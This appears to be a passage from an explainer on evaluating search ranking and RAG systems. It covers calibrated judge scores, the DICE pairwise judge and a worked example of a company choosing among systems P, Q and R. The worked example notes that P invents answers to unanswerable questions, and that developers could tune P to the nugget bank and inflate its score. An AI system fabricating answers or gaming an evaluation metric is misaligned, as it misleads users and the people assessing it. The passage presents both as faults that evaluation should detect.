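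Ratings from different questions can't be compared, because each reflects only how an answer did against other answers to the same question. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for document ranking, the task of ordering the documents found for a search query.

Their judge first scores documents in groups of ten. Software converts the differences into preferences and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each document a strength *θ* that has meaning only within its query. The judge then checks each document against five yes/no criteria: whether it is on topic, contains useful information, discusses the particular thing the query names, answers the query directly, and treats the subject in depth. The criteria are the same for all queries, so they can link the scales:

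P(document *i* passes criterion *c* on query *j*) = logistic( *γ*_c × (*s*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − *β*_c) ).

Here *β*_c is the difficulty of the criterion, and *γ*_c is how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. For each query, the software estimates the stretch *s*ⱼ and shift *a*ⱼ that best fit the yes/no answers. The calibrated score is *s*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ. Because *s*ⱼ is positive, calibration never changes the order within a query.

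The next table applies the published values for "answers the query directly" (*γ* = 1.16, *β* = 0.71) to two invented queries with a stretch of 1.

| Query | Tournament strength | Shift | Calibrated score | Chance of a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many good documents | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 71% |
| Hardly any good documents | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 12% |

Both documents did equally well against their rivals, but only one is likely to help the user.

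Schmidt and colleagues checked the scores against blind grades from 46 paid annotators. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. In 185 comparisons of two ranking models, the annotators agreed with only one of two metrics, either the new one or the one based on the benchmarks' existing labels. They agreed with the new metric in 72.4% of these comparisons, compared with about 53% expected by chance. When the new metric's margin was below 0.02, it did no better than guessing.

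The study does not show that the method works for RAG answers, and Schmidt and colleagues mention chatbot arenas only as a future use. The study measures perceived relevance, not correctness, and the annotators answered questions that deliberately resembled the criteria. Cohere, which funded the study and employed the researchers, sells two of the 14 ranking models tested.

Comparing a few RAG systems would also provide little data for the calibration. Each query in the main experiments had about 150 documents, whereas three answers judged on five criteria give only 15 yes/no results for estimating two numbers per question. A small team could instead publish pass rates beside win rates. In the study, pass rates alone separated about as many pairs of ranking models as the full method did.

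### Giving the pairwise judge a gold answer

*DICE* (Liu, Ma and Qu, 2025) combines the two approaches by including a gold answer in the judge's prompt, along with both systems' answers and retrieved passages. It ranks a correct answer first, then a partly correct one, then an admission that the information is insufficient, and a wrong answer last.

On 70 questions about Chinese finance, DICE with DeepSeek-R1 agreed with a panel of three experts 85.7% of the time (95% interval 76% to 92%), compared with 45.7% for verdicts derived from RAGAS scores. The test was fairly easy, because one system used a 7-billion-parameter language model and the other used a 0.5-billion-parameter model. RAGAS also had no gold answer, so we can't attribute the gap to comparing answers in pairs.

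Liu and colleagues also ranked eight systems with 16 matches instead of 28 by pairing systems with similar ratings, and got the same order. DICE suits teams that already have gold answers, but they still need to count missing facts and unsupported claims separately.

### A plan for choosing between three systems

Suppose the ferry company is choosing between systems P, Q and R. It has 300 customer questions, 40 of which its documents can't answer. Each system answers every question once, and the company stores the answers and the retrieved passages. Before any scoring, it decides which faults would rule a system out.

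The pairwise screen compares all three pairs of systems on each of 300 questions, in both orders, which takes 1,800 calls. At the price given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, $12 per 1,000 judgments, those calls cost about $22. If the questions are unrelated, 300 are enough to detect a true win rate of about 59% after correction for three comparisons. The judge should come from a different model family than the systems.

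For the nugget bank, staff choose 40 of the 260 answerable questions at random. PrefNugget alone would produce too few nuggets, because three systems make only three pairs per question and so at most three nuggets. Following Dietz, staff read the documents and the answers, which are shuffled and have system names hidden, and write down what matters before they see any suggestion from a model. They label each nugget "must have", "should have" or "avoid". A language model may then tidy the wording and match nuggets to answers. If it also proposes facts from the documents, staff should list these separately so they can report scores with and without them. At the pace of TREC's assessors, 40 banks would take about 100 hours, but narrow customer questions should take much less.

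The citation check covers all 300 questions. A model labels one pair at a time, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cites, as full, partial or no support, the same labels Thakur and colleagues used. Factual sentences without a citation count as unsupported. Staff label 100 of the same pairs without seeing the model's labels, and separately count how often each system correctly refuses to answer.

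For the human sample, people who handle customer enquiries compare the top two systems on 50 random questions, again without seeing the systems' names. Here is an example with invented results.

| Result | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, ties as half wins | 62% | 53% | 35% |
| Must-have nuggets stated in full | 70% | 72% | 55% |
| Sentences with full support | 78% | 94% | 95% |
| Correct refusals, out of 40 | 12 | 34 | 36 |

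R loses to the other two systems, omits the most facts, and has citations hardly better than Q's. Staff read some of its answers to confirm that the facts are missing, then drop R.

P beats Q with 171 of 300 points (57%). But 31 of those points came from the 40 unanswerable questions, mostly because P invented an answer where Q refused. On the other 260 questions, P got 54% of the points, which is within noise. In the human sample, people preferred Q on 27 questions and P on 15, with 8 ties, while the judge gave P 58% on the same questions. The human result alone isn't conclusive (*p* ≈ 0.09), but the citation check also favors Q and the coverage scores give no reason to prefer P, so the company should choose Q.

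Other disagreements call for different checks.

| Disagreement | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge prefers one system, but another covers more nuggets | Whether the winning answers contain useful facts outside the bank, or only more text | Add the useful facts and rescore every system; if there are none, give the win rate less weight unless people also prefer the winner |
| One system covers more, but another has better citations | Whether the extra facts have support | Count only supported nuggets, and apply the limits set in advance for harmful claims |
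| The judge and people prefer different systems | Each system's win rate under both, on the same questions | If the judge favours one system, collect more human comparisons instead of more verdicts |
| The model and staff disagree on nugget or citation labels | Whether the errors fall mainly on one system | Correct the prompt, relabel all systems and check a fresh sample |
| No measure separates the leaders | Whether the intervals are narrow enough to exclude a difference that matters | Add questions if they aren't; otherwise choose on price, speed or ease of maintenance |

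If P's developers change its prompt so that it refuses more often, the company should compare the new version with Q on questions the developers haven't seen. The nugget bank is still useful for finding regressions on the old questions, but a higher score could just mean that the developers tuned P to its nuggets.
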